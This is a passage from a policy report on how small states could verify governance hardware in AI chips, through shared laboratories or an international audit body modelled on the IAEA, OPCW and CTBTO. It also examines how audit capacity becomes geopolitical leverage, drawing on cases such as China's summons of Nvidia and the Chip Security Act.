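It spends $20 million on equipment and premises, including four electron microscopes at $3 million each.

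| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 staff | $10 million | Assumes $200,000 each; Britain's Huawei centre had 39 staff |
| Upkeep | $2 million | Assumes a tenth of the purchase price |
| Replacing equipment and fittings every eight years | $2.5 million | Assumption |
| 30 complete devices for testing | $0.9 million | Assumes $30,000 each |
| Travel, couriers and factory visits | $0.6 million | Assumption |
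| Total | $16 million | $1.6 million per member, if all pay equally |

The total is about three times ABACC's budget. Each member would also need three to five engineers at home to rebuild the firmware and question the laboratory's findings, bringing its costs to $2.2–2.6 million a year. That is about 4% a year of Estonia's illustrative $60 million chip order, compared with 12 to 23% for a laboratory of its own.

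At the speed of the Bochum trial, the laboratory could fully examine about 14 processors a year. This assumes that its microscopes run three-quarters of the time and that each processor measures 5 square millimetres and has ten layers. The laboratory could examine one processor from each member's delivery to look for an off-switch in the masks, and have four examinations left for rechecking doubtful results.

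The laboratory could instead photograph one layer of about 140 processors a year. At that rate, a joint sample of 300 would take about two years. If the factory distributes chips at random, this sample could replace ten separate samples of nearly the same size. The laboratory could not inspect a leading-edge AI chip.

### Where a shared laboratory could fail

A large member could dominate the laboratory by threatening to leave. Suppose one state buys 55% of the group's chips and the other nine buy 5% each. If they all paid in proportion to their purchases, the large state would pay $8.8 million a year and each small one $0.8 million. If the large state left, each remaining member's bill would more than double, to about $1.8 million. If the members instead split half the cost equally and half in proportion to purchases, each small state would pay $1.2 million, and the large state's departure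 would raise that by about half.

Help from a powerful outsider can create dependence too. Marzo said that the US Department of Energy had supported the training of ABACC's inspectors and donated $400,000 for surveillance equipment, where ABACC lacked money and experience. American help could be just as useful to a chip laboratory, but it could also make the laboratory dependent on the United States when many of the chips it inspected would be American.

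Security clearance would give governments another way to interfere. Clearances for Britain's Huawei centre typically took six months, and they might take longer for a laboratory with staff from ten countries. If the supplier's government vetted the staff, it could reject the most capable people. Member states could agree on a deadline for clearance decisions and a limit on how many people a government may refuse.

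Chip companies would also want to hire the people the laboratory trains. ABACC's officers earned about twice the usual pay for similar jobs in their countries, and the Brazilians paid no tax at home. A 50% rise in staff costs would bring the chip laboratory's total to $21 million, or $2.1 million per member, and the largest chip companies could probably still offer higher pay. Members could instead lend engineers for two or three years and keep their jobs open at home. ABACC's part-time inspectors come from industry, but an engineer on loan from one of Nvidia's suppliers would have a conflict of interest.

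Staff who change jobs can take secrets with them. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2 nm technology. The prosecutors alleged that one of the three had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, an equipment supplier, and obtained the information from former colleagues. A leaked layout could help a competitor copy a guarantee processor or help an attacker find its weak points.

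Giving every member a copy of the layout would make a leak more likely. If each of ten national copies had an independent 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be about 63%, compared with 18% for a single copy with a 2% yearly risk. The members should therefore keep one copy, on computers with no outside connection, in a room that is opened only when staff from at least two states are present. They would still have to agree on a host country, and some members may have little trust in the country the supplier trusts most.

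## Setting up an international audit body

Ten states with a shared laboratory can examine the chips they buy, but they can't watch a factory make them. An international audit body could, if the governments that host the factories joined it or at least let its inspectors in. Nobody has created such a body for AI chips, but three organisations do similar work on nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests for most of the world's states. Their records give some idea of what a small state could expect as a member.

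### Following a chip from the design to the buyer

Aarne and Petrie make the most detailed proposal. Their audit body would start with a stopgap standard based on existing technology and then settle on a permanent design. Adapting a commercial security module would be quickest, but they expect such modules to have weaknesses, because chip companies rush products to market and most buyers can't judge how secure those products are. They think the most suspicious states may accept only a new design that rivals develop together.

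During production, the body's staff would watch the factory on site and through cameras, with perhaps one person from each major bloc present at all times. Engineers could lock some machines to make only the approved guarantee processor until a representative of the body authorises a change. The body would also check factory employees for links to intelligence agencies.

Keeping one observer at a post day and night takes about five employees. If four blocs each staffed a post this way at each of six sites (the chip factory, the mask maker, the packaging plant, the enclosure assembler and two test sites), the audit body would need about 120 observers. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $24 million a year.

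Chipmakers normally test their own chips. Under this scheme, somebody else would test every guarantee processor, and each processor would be assigned to a test site at random. If a saboteur controlled one of ten sites, a single bad chip would have a 10% chance of going there, but the chance of 20 bad chips all going there would be one in 10^20. If one bloc controlled five of the sites, those chances would be 50% and about one in a million. Random assignment helps only if the honest sites would detect altered chips, and automated tests would probably miss a Trojan triggered only by one particular number.

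The body would therefore also take about one in 1,000 finished devices for closer examination, or 5,000 a year if factories shipped five million. A laboratory like the one costed above for ten states could photograph one layer in each of about 140 guarantee processors a year, so the body would need 36 such laboratories. It would need only four if it photographed one in ten of the sampled devices.

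Devices would travel between sites in packaging that reveals tampering, and buyers would receive randomly chosen devices. Outside researchers could also apply for randomly chosen devices to attack, and the body would pay for the flaws they found. It would also hire teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production process. Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the oversight procedures. The most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly prevent independent critics from examining them.

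| Step | What a relying state gains | What it must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a design | Written reasons for each choice | That someone in the room could spot a bad reason |
| Watch the factory | Rivals who watch each other | That the observers understand what the machines are doing |
| Test every chip elsewhere | No maker approves its own chips | The test programs, and most of the test sites |
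| Examine a sample | Evidence about the silicon | The laboratories and the layout they compare it with |
| Assign devices at random | Protection against a batch made for one victim | That shippers follow the draw |
| Pay outsiders for flaws | Critics who owe the supplier nothing | That they don't sell the flaw to an intelligence agency instead |

A state that relies on the body's audits could check the random draws of devices itself. If the body published the serial numbers and used a public source of random numbers, one engineer could confirm that the right devices had arrived.

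Aarne and Petrie think these measures would make production an unattractive target, so attackers would turn to devices already in use. The body would therefore keep a register of governance devices, other AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and inspect some of each at random. Devices could log every loss of power, and owners would have to explain each one, because someone may have switched off a chip to tamper with it.

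### Three bodies in figures

The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the monitoring network that grew out of the seismologists' work in Geneva. The figures below are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

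| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 193 | 187 signatories |
| Yearly budget | €160 million for nuclear verification | €80 million | $130 million |
| Laboratories in member states | Two dozen | 30 | 16 planned |
| Who judges the evidence | The agency, which reports to its board | The organisation's staff, using the laboratories' results | Each member for itself |

### The IAEA and equipment it did not build

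More than 20 governments and the European Commission run support programmes for the IAEA's inspectors. The United States started the first in 1977. These programmes develop instruments, train staff and lend experts to the agency, and the experts' own governments pay their salaries.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but sends many samples to laboratories in member states. Its inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with cotton cloths that pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency replaces the plant's name with a code and sends material from the same place to more than one laboratory. A laboratory that wanted to protect an ally or frame an enemy would therefore have trouble telling which sample to falsify. An audit body could similarly hide whose delivery a chip came from, but it could not hide which company designed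 the chip.

IAEA inspectors also use cameras and detectors they didn't build, and they share some of these with the operator of the plant they are checking. Before the agency approves an instrument, specialists who had no part in designing it try to defeat it. The instrument signs its data close to the sensor, and a sealed housing protects the sensor and electronics. Inspectors can test the instrument on reference material whose properties they know but the operator doesn't.

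An audit body could check a supplier's test equipment in much the same way, by feeding in a few chips that it had secretly altered and seeing whether the equipment flagged them. However, the specialists who look for weaknesses in the IAEA's instruments often work for national laboratories in a handful of rich members. Smaller members can read the agency's rules for this work but can rarely repeat the work themselves.

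Chip inspectors would also need to arrive before the factory closed the secure enclosures. Inspectors at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant similarly compared the pipework with the drawings during construction, because they would have little chance of seeing it once the plant was running.

### The OPCW's examinations for laboratories

The OPCW sends samples from investigations to laboratories it has designated. To qualify, a laboratory must take proficiency tests, in which it has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals in samples with unknown contents. It needs at least two As and a B in three successive tests. If it reports a chemical that isn't there, it fails the test. Designated laboratories must keep taking tests, and they lose their status, at least temporarily, if their results slip.

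The OPCW sends portions of each real sample to at least two designated laboratories, along with control samples, so the laboratories can't assume that every sample contains something.

Nobody tests chip laboratories this way now. An audit body could start before any governance hardware exists, using ordinary commercial chips. It could repeat the Bochum trial several times a year with different alterations and publish each laboratory's misses and false alarms. A state that relies on a laboratory would then know how often it overlooks a replaced cell at 28 nm, which most laboratories have never had to disclose.

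The tests have not spread expertise evenly. Most designated laboratories are in Europe, Asia and North America. Africa and Latin America had none for more than 20 years, until one in Brazil qualified. Every laboratory must meet the same standard, which takes expensive instruments and years of practice. The OPCW has tried to help with training and a new technology centre near The Hague, which opened in 2023 and cost about €34 million, mostly from voluntary contributions.

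### Who can analyse the test-ban data

The CTBTO gives every signatory access to its monitoring data and to the bulletins its analysts prepare. The treaty leaves it to the members to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, partly because governments didn't want an international official to make such a serious accusation.

A member therefore needs people who can interpret the data. About 140 signatories have a national data centre of some kind, and around 50 have none. Fewer than 140 could challenge another country's analysis, since some centres consist of a few people with other duties. Far fewer take part in the organisation's exercises, in which the centres analyse an invented suspicious event. There seems to be no public count of members that could reach a conclusion without help.

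The organisation tries to close this gap by training analysts, lending equipment and giving members free software, called NDC-in-a-box, for processing the data. A chip audit body could likewise give members software for comparing images with a layout. Once the images exist, a small state can examine them on ordinary computers, and it could concentrate on the parts it cares about most, such as the circuit that can disable the AI chip.

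### Whether inequality shrank or moved inside

The IAEA has sometimes made weaker states less dependent on stronger ones for information. In early 2003 the United States wanted the UN Security Council to support a war against Iraq. Six undecided members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) had little intelligence of their own on Iraqi weapons. On 7 March the IAEA told the council that documents Washington had supplied about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency had found glaring errors in them within hours. The United States failed to win enough votes and invaded anyway, but the six had at least heard from a source that wasn't a party to the dispute.

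The IAEA relies heavily on its stronger members for tips. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to help by hunting for secret data centres and suspicious changes in researchers' behaviour. They cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor, as a case where intelligence agencies helped to find an undeclared nuclear site. But Israel bombed the site in September 2007, and the IAEA received intelligence about it from the United States only in April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. A state that found a secret data centre might likewise tell a chip audit body only when it suited that state.

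Recruitment can bring national interests into an audit body. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, UNSCOM, borrowed most of its experts from governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American agents had worked among the inspectors and used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Its successor, UNMOVIC, hired inspectors as UN employees. A chip inspector on loan from an intelligence agency would have similar opportunities, since inspectors would learn which weaknesses the body's laboratories can and can't detect.

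Large members also have an advantage because they provide much of the money. Many international bodies divide costs roughly as the United Nations does, with the United States paying about 22% and China about 20%. If an audit body cost $100 million a year, Estonia's share would be under $50,000, compared with more than $1 million for membership of the ten-state laboratory. If neither great power joined, Estonia would still pay less than $90,000. But if both joined and one then withheld its payments, the body would lose about a fifth of its income.

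The inequality between states seems to have shrunk most where a body could give every member the raw data and the tools to analyze it, as the CTBTO does, and least where the work needs rare laboratories. Chip audits need both, so small states would probably be able to check the conclusions but have much less influence over how the laboratories produce the images.

### Choices for the founders

The audit body could run its own laboratory or contract the work out. Its own laboratory would protect it from a host government that stops issuing visas or export licences to contractors. But a laboratory able to open leading-edge chips might cost $50–200 million to set up, and it would still need a host country. The IAEA and the OPCW both combine a central laboratory with contractors. The audit body could do the same, using its central laboratory to prepare coded samples, examine the contractors and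 recheck disputed chips.

The IAEA's statute puts competence first in hiring staff, then asks the agency to consider wide geographical recruitment and members' contributions. A chip audit body that hired purely on merit would probably draw most of its staff from the few countries with chip industries, while strict national quotas could leave it with nobody able to prepare a chip for examination. The founders could require everyone who examines chips to pass the same blind test, and apply nationality rules to teams instead of posts so that no team comes from a single bloc. They could also reserve junior posts with training for states that rely on the audits.

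The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which prevents lifelong careers there but also forces out experienced people. Seven years may be too short for chip imaging, where training alone takes several years. The host of an inspection can also exclude experienced inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors assigned to it. The audit body's founders could let a host reject a few named inspectors but not everyone from one country.

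**Publication of findings.** The IAEA keeps most details about individual states confidential. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a tension in the UN's scientific panel on AI, where governments want assessments that take politics into account but scientists lose credibility if governments influence them. An audit body could publish how many chips it examined, who chose them and which teams disagreed, without revealing the chips' layout. It could withhold the details of a serious flaw until there was a fix, as long as it warned all members at once.

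**Voting rules.** The chemical weapons treaty and the test-ban treaty have almost opposite rules for inspections that one member demands of another.

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| What happens without a vote | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it, within 12 hours | 30 to approve it |

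The chemical rule is better for a small state with few allies, because the accused state needs 31 votes to block an inspection. Neither rule has been tested in practice, because no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty and the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia.

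**Factories in non-member states.** Taiwan is the hardest case. It makes most of the world's leading-edge chips but has no seat at the UN, and China would object to any arrangement that treated it as a state. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under older agreements, one of which also involves the United States. A chip audit body could try something similar.

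Members could also use their buying power by agreeing to buy only devices from factories that admit the body's inspectors. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe can inspect factories in India and China because companies that refuse can lose the right to sell to American and European patients. The chemical weapons treaty restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. Without the United States and China, though, the chip body's members would represent at most about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity, so Nvidia might sell its chips to other buyers instead.

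### What the United Nations has set up so far

The UN has created places to discuss AI but no inspectorate. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

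According to a United Nations transcript, one of the participants who opened a session there recalled that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for common ways to verify the most advanced AI systems. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the chairs' summary, which noted lasting gaps between countries in computing power, skills and technical capacity. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments can't review the powers of the panel and the Dialogue until 2027 or 2028. He called persuading the United States to invest in the UN "an extremely uphill task".

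The UN document closest to the subject is the Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which doesn't represent the UN's official position. The board writes that rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software to be confident that there are no backdoors. It also reports that experts disagree widely about hardware that states could use to verify each other's AI. The most optimistic thought it could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

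In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister issued a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which more than 20 leaders signed. Quadratín Chihuahua's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026) reports that they want mandatory safety tests for advanced models and ask UN members to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI becomes too capable or dangerous. The proposal is for negotiations and concerns AI models rather than chips.

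A body made up of the first signatories would leave out the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, which have many of the main chip factories. It would include the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML; Germany and Singapore, which have large factories for older chips; and Ireland, where Intel has an advanced plant.

Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that China's rival project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. If two bodies eventually certified governance hardware, a state relying on outside audits might have to choose between them, or might benefit from comparing their findings.

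OpenAI and Anthropic both want an international AI body, Gizmodo reports in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. One candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Guterres leaves at the end of December. The choice of his successor is critical, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, though a secretary-general who promotes an audit body can't give it access to factories.

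### Could the body get into the factories?

There are good reasons to think an international audit body couldn't send observers into chip factories. Chipmakers guard their methods closely, and Taiwan has prosecuted people over the alleged theft of TSMC's. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a Chinese observer in a factory that uses American technology might need a licence from the US government.

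Governments can also withdraw access. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members, and that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

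Kozyulin's objection is stronger for software than for chips, which still come from very few factories. But Ansari estimates that chipmaking could become too dispersed for this kind of governance by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. Governance hardware might not be in wide use until 2032 to 2034, so an audit body's founders could easily be too late if they waited for a universal treaty.

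Rivals have let each other's inspectors into sensitive places before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, in Utah. They stayed at the gates and checked what came out. This protected the production methods, but it worked only because a banned missile is large enough to recognise from outside. Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would have to take samples away to a laboratory.

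Harack and colleagues answer sceptics by starting from pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. They still conclude that states could verify rules for computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and add a jointly checked data centre for confidential computations. Inspectors could therefore verify a lot without entering a leading-edge chip factory, although someone would still have to oversee the production of the devices.

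A narrower body might also need much less access than the critics assume. It could oversee only the guarantee processor, made with 28 nm or older technology in a member state such as Germany or Singapore. A standard 300 mm silicon wafer has room for about 13,000 chips of 5 square millimetres, so five million guarantee processors would take fewer than 400 wafers, or perhaps 450 allowing for rejects. A factory that processes 40,000 wafers a month handles that many in well under a day. Each wafer takes two or three months to finish, but the body could concentrate production in one or two supervised runs a year and leave the factory alone the rest of the time.

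This seems the most realistic way to begin, because it doesn't require China or the United States to open a factory, or Taiwan to join any organization. The founders would still need a company to design its AI chips around the body's processor, and Nvidia has little reason to do that for a small share of its market. The audit would also not cover the AI chip itself.

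## How the ability to audit becomes a means of pressure

A state that can audit governance hardware can learn things about it that most other states can't, and it can use that knowledge to pressure them. Governments have long used other shared technical systems in the same way. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how, and much of its theory applies to audits.

### Watching and cutting off

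Global networks often depend on a few hubs. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their case studies is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system most banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

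Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network. The advantage is presumably larger when other actors can't easily leave the network.

If fifty states relied on one laboratory to inspect their chips, its host government might learn what the laboratory knows about the chips' layouts and weaknesses, and could stop it from issuing certificates. The stronger state would also benefit because a state without auditors can't tell whether a warning about its chips is true, whereas a bank disconnected from the SWIFT payment messaging network can see that it has lost access.

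| Form of pressure | What the stronger state does | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Finds a flaw and keeps it for its own use | A Windows flaw known to the NSA, until 2017 |
| Conditional approval | Demands something in return for a certificate | Russian reviews of Western source code, 2010s |
| Allegation | Claims that there is a flaw without showing it | China and Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 |
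| Blocking updates | Stops fixes from reaching devices | Huawei phones, 2019–20 |
| Withholding tools | Cuts off experts, software or AI models | Two Anthropic models, 2026 |
| Punishing auditors | Penalises someone for publishing a finding | TechInsights, 2025 |

Large states have several kinds of power, so it can be hard to tell which one gave them leverage. A useful test is whether a small state with an excellent laboratory would probably have succeeded too. If so, the leverage came from the ability to audit. If not, it more likely came from a large market or control over exports.

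### Flaws kept secret and code shown for a certificate

The NSA used a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to *The Washington Post*, and told Microsoft about it only after somebody had stolen the agency's attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many users had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, although Britain is one of the NSA's closest partners.

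Any state with good enough engineers could have found and used that flaw, so in this case the leverage did come from the ability to audit. Governance hardware would offer similar opportunities. An agency that found a way around the training limit could exempt its own chips while still certifying everyone else's.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours, which gives the government early access to flaws. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered the Log4j flaw, which affected a large share of the world's servers, and told the software's volunteer developers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly. A state that hires foreign auditors should ask whether a law like this requires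 them to tell their own government first.

A government can also require access to a product's source code before certifying it. Reuters reported in 2017 that Russia had required this of several Western companies that wanted to sell there. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) let Echelon, a Russian testing company with military connections, examine the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect intruders. HPE said the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the building. Reuters found no sign that the review had led to an attack. Symantec refused such reviews because it did not consider the laboratory independent enough.

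Suppliers admitted the reviewers to gain access to the Russian market, and what the reviewers could learn depended on their skill. If a flexHEG's source code were published, such reviewers would gain little from special access to it. But its confidential layout would still be very useful to an attacker, so a supplier has reason to ask what else a certifier's employer does.

### China's summons of Nvidia

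On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), reports that the regulator asked the company to explain the risks and submit supporting material. The summons came two weeks after Washington approved H20 exports again and days after trade talks in Stockholm, according to Chen's *For Nvidia* (2025).

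Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice, which referred to serious security issues that had recently come to light but did not describe any. The notice pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as having revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. None of this shows that the H20 can be tracked or shut down remotely.

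Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). In August it published a blog post opposing both backdoors and kill switches, which it said would help hackers. Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because outsiders can't inspect the H20's proprietary design. The Chinese regulator that summoned the company does not appear to have published any technical findings since.

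The fines were too small to worry Nvidia. Geopolitechs puts the maximum for a company under the laws in question at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review like the one the memory maker Micron failed in 2023. After that 51-day review, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and private companies also became wary of them.

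Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The summons can't explain all of that fall. Washington had blocked the chip from April to July, and Nvidia's finance chief later blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for orders that never came. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip.

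The trade has not recovered. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington continues to allow sales of the newer H200 case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its last quarter.

If Estonia had made China's accusation with the same evidence, Nvidia would have risked losing an order of perhaps $60 million and would probably have done little more than reply politely. China's leverage came from its market and its power over Chinese buyers. Audit capacity mattered mainly because hardly anyone outside Nvidia had enough to settle the question. The dispute gave other states that used Nvidia's chips no information about whether theirs were safe.

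A proposal for governance hardware can also create suspicion before the hardware exists. In this dispute, American politicians were publicly discussing location tracking, and the Chinese regulator used that discussion as evidence about a chip already on sale.

### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Huizenga offered a detailed version for the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final wording may differ.

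| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department would have to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible security mechanisms |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported AI chips |
| 2 years | Assess possible improvements, then repeat this yearly for three years |

The mechanism would have to show whether somebody had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. It could be a periodic inspection or a statement by a trusted company that it still controls the chips. That company would normally have to be American or a subsidiary of one, though the Commerce secretary could approve others. A third option is to ping the chip from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than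 500 km away.

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that his team had compared five categories of method and found that only physical inspections and pinging were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. The team thinks pinging still has serious limitations and that inspections would be useful for following up suspicious results.

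Nvidia's industry association said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements might not be feasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's claim is plausible because Nvidia already has a tool that customers use to prove where their chips are, but only he has described the conversation.

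By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Congress had not yet published or passed the final package. Beijing had already objected in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the plan to combine the bills.

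Under Huizenga's version of the bill, the Commerce Department could keep a record of where each exported AI chip is and who uses it, and could require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is, so the United States could track chips in other countries without giving those countries similar information about its own.

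Requirements could also vary by region and by company, so two neighbouring countries might face different demands. The original Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, offered larger and faster shipments to partners whose chips carried the new mechanisms. This offer is attractive to a state that has waited months for a licence, and Washington could later make it less generous.

A clause in Huizenga's text gives only limited assurance to a buyer worried about a kill switch. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce secretary to require a kill switch, or location tracking that needs changes to the hardware, but it doesn't forbid the secretary to require them under another law.

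Nvidia has started to build part of this system itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the chips' identity and location. Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) that the Commerce Department uses the tool's records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, around 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

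*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's tool is open source. A state can read its code but may still have no say over who receives the records. New American rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive whose company operates in Malaysia told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

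The United States has the leverage to make chip companies report where their chips are because it controls exports and because American companies design most AI chips. Even with the world's best chip laboratory, Estonia could not make Nvidia report the location of chips in Texas. But once the register of chip locations exists, it will add to American audit capacity. A host state could ask for a live copy of every record about chips on its soil and for control of some of the servers that ping them.

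### China bars TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put 14 foreign organisations on its "unreliable entity list", including the Canadian teardown company TechInsights. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that the listing bars the company from doing business with organisations or individuals in China. Global Trade Alert's *China* reports that the listing also covers nine subsidiaries, and gives no end date for the measure.

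The ministry gave broad reasons for the list as a whole. A summary by AllMind AI mentions cooperating with Taiwan on military and technological matters and helping to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not publicly identify an error in any TechInsights report.

China blacklisted TechInsights, a Canadian research company, after it had embarrassed Huawei more than once. TechInsights helped reveal that TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American sanctions. TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. TechInsights then took apart the newer Ascend 910C. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) interprets the listing as a sign that Beijing wants to protect its chipmakers. The listing was probably also part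 of a wider trade dispute, since China announced new controls on rare-earth exports the same day, as Ji and Ma report in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*.

The punishment didn't stop the teardowns. In December 2025 TechInsights published an analysis of the processor in Huawei's newest phone and identified the Chinese manufacturing process used to make it. A laboratory needs only a few samples, and it can often get them through a third country.

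This case shows both kinds of power. TechInsights had the skill to produce evidence that the American government could use against TSMC, but the possible fine depended on American export law. China responded by banning TechInsights, relying on the size of its market. A ban by a small state would not have done the company much harm.

A relying state that hires a commercial laboratory should find out where the laboratory's other customers are. A laboratory with large Chinese or American clients may hesitate to publish a finding that angers the clients' government. TechInsights now has less to lose in China than its competitors, which might make it a bolder auditor of Chinese chips. The state could also agree in the contract to compensate the laboratory for business it loses because of an honest report.

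### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in *Lawfare*, describes this as the start of a licensing system in practice, although the executive order issued that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

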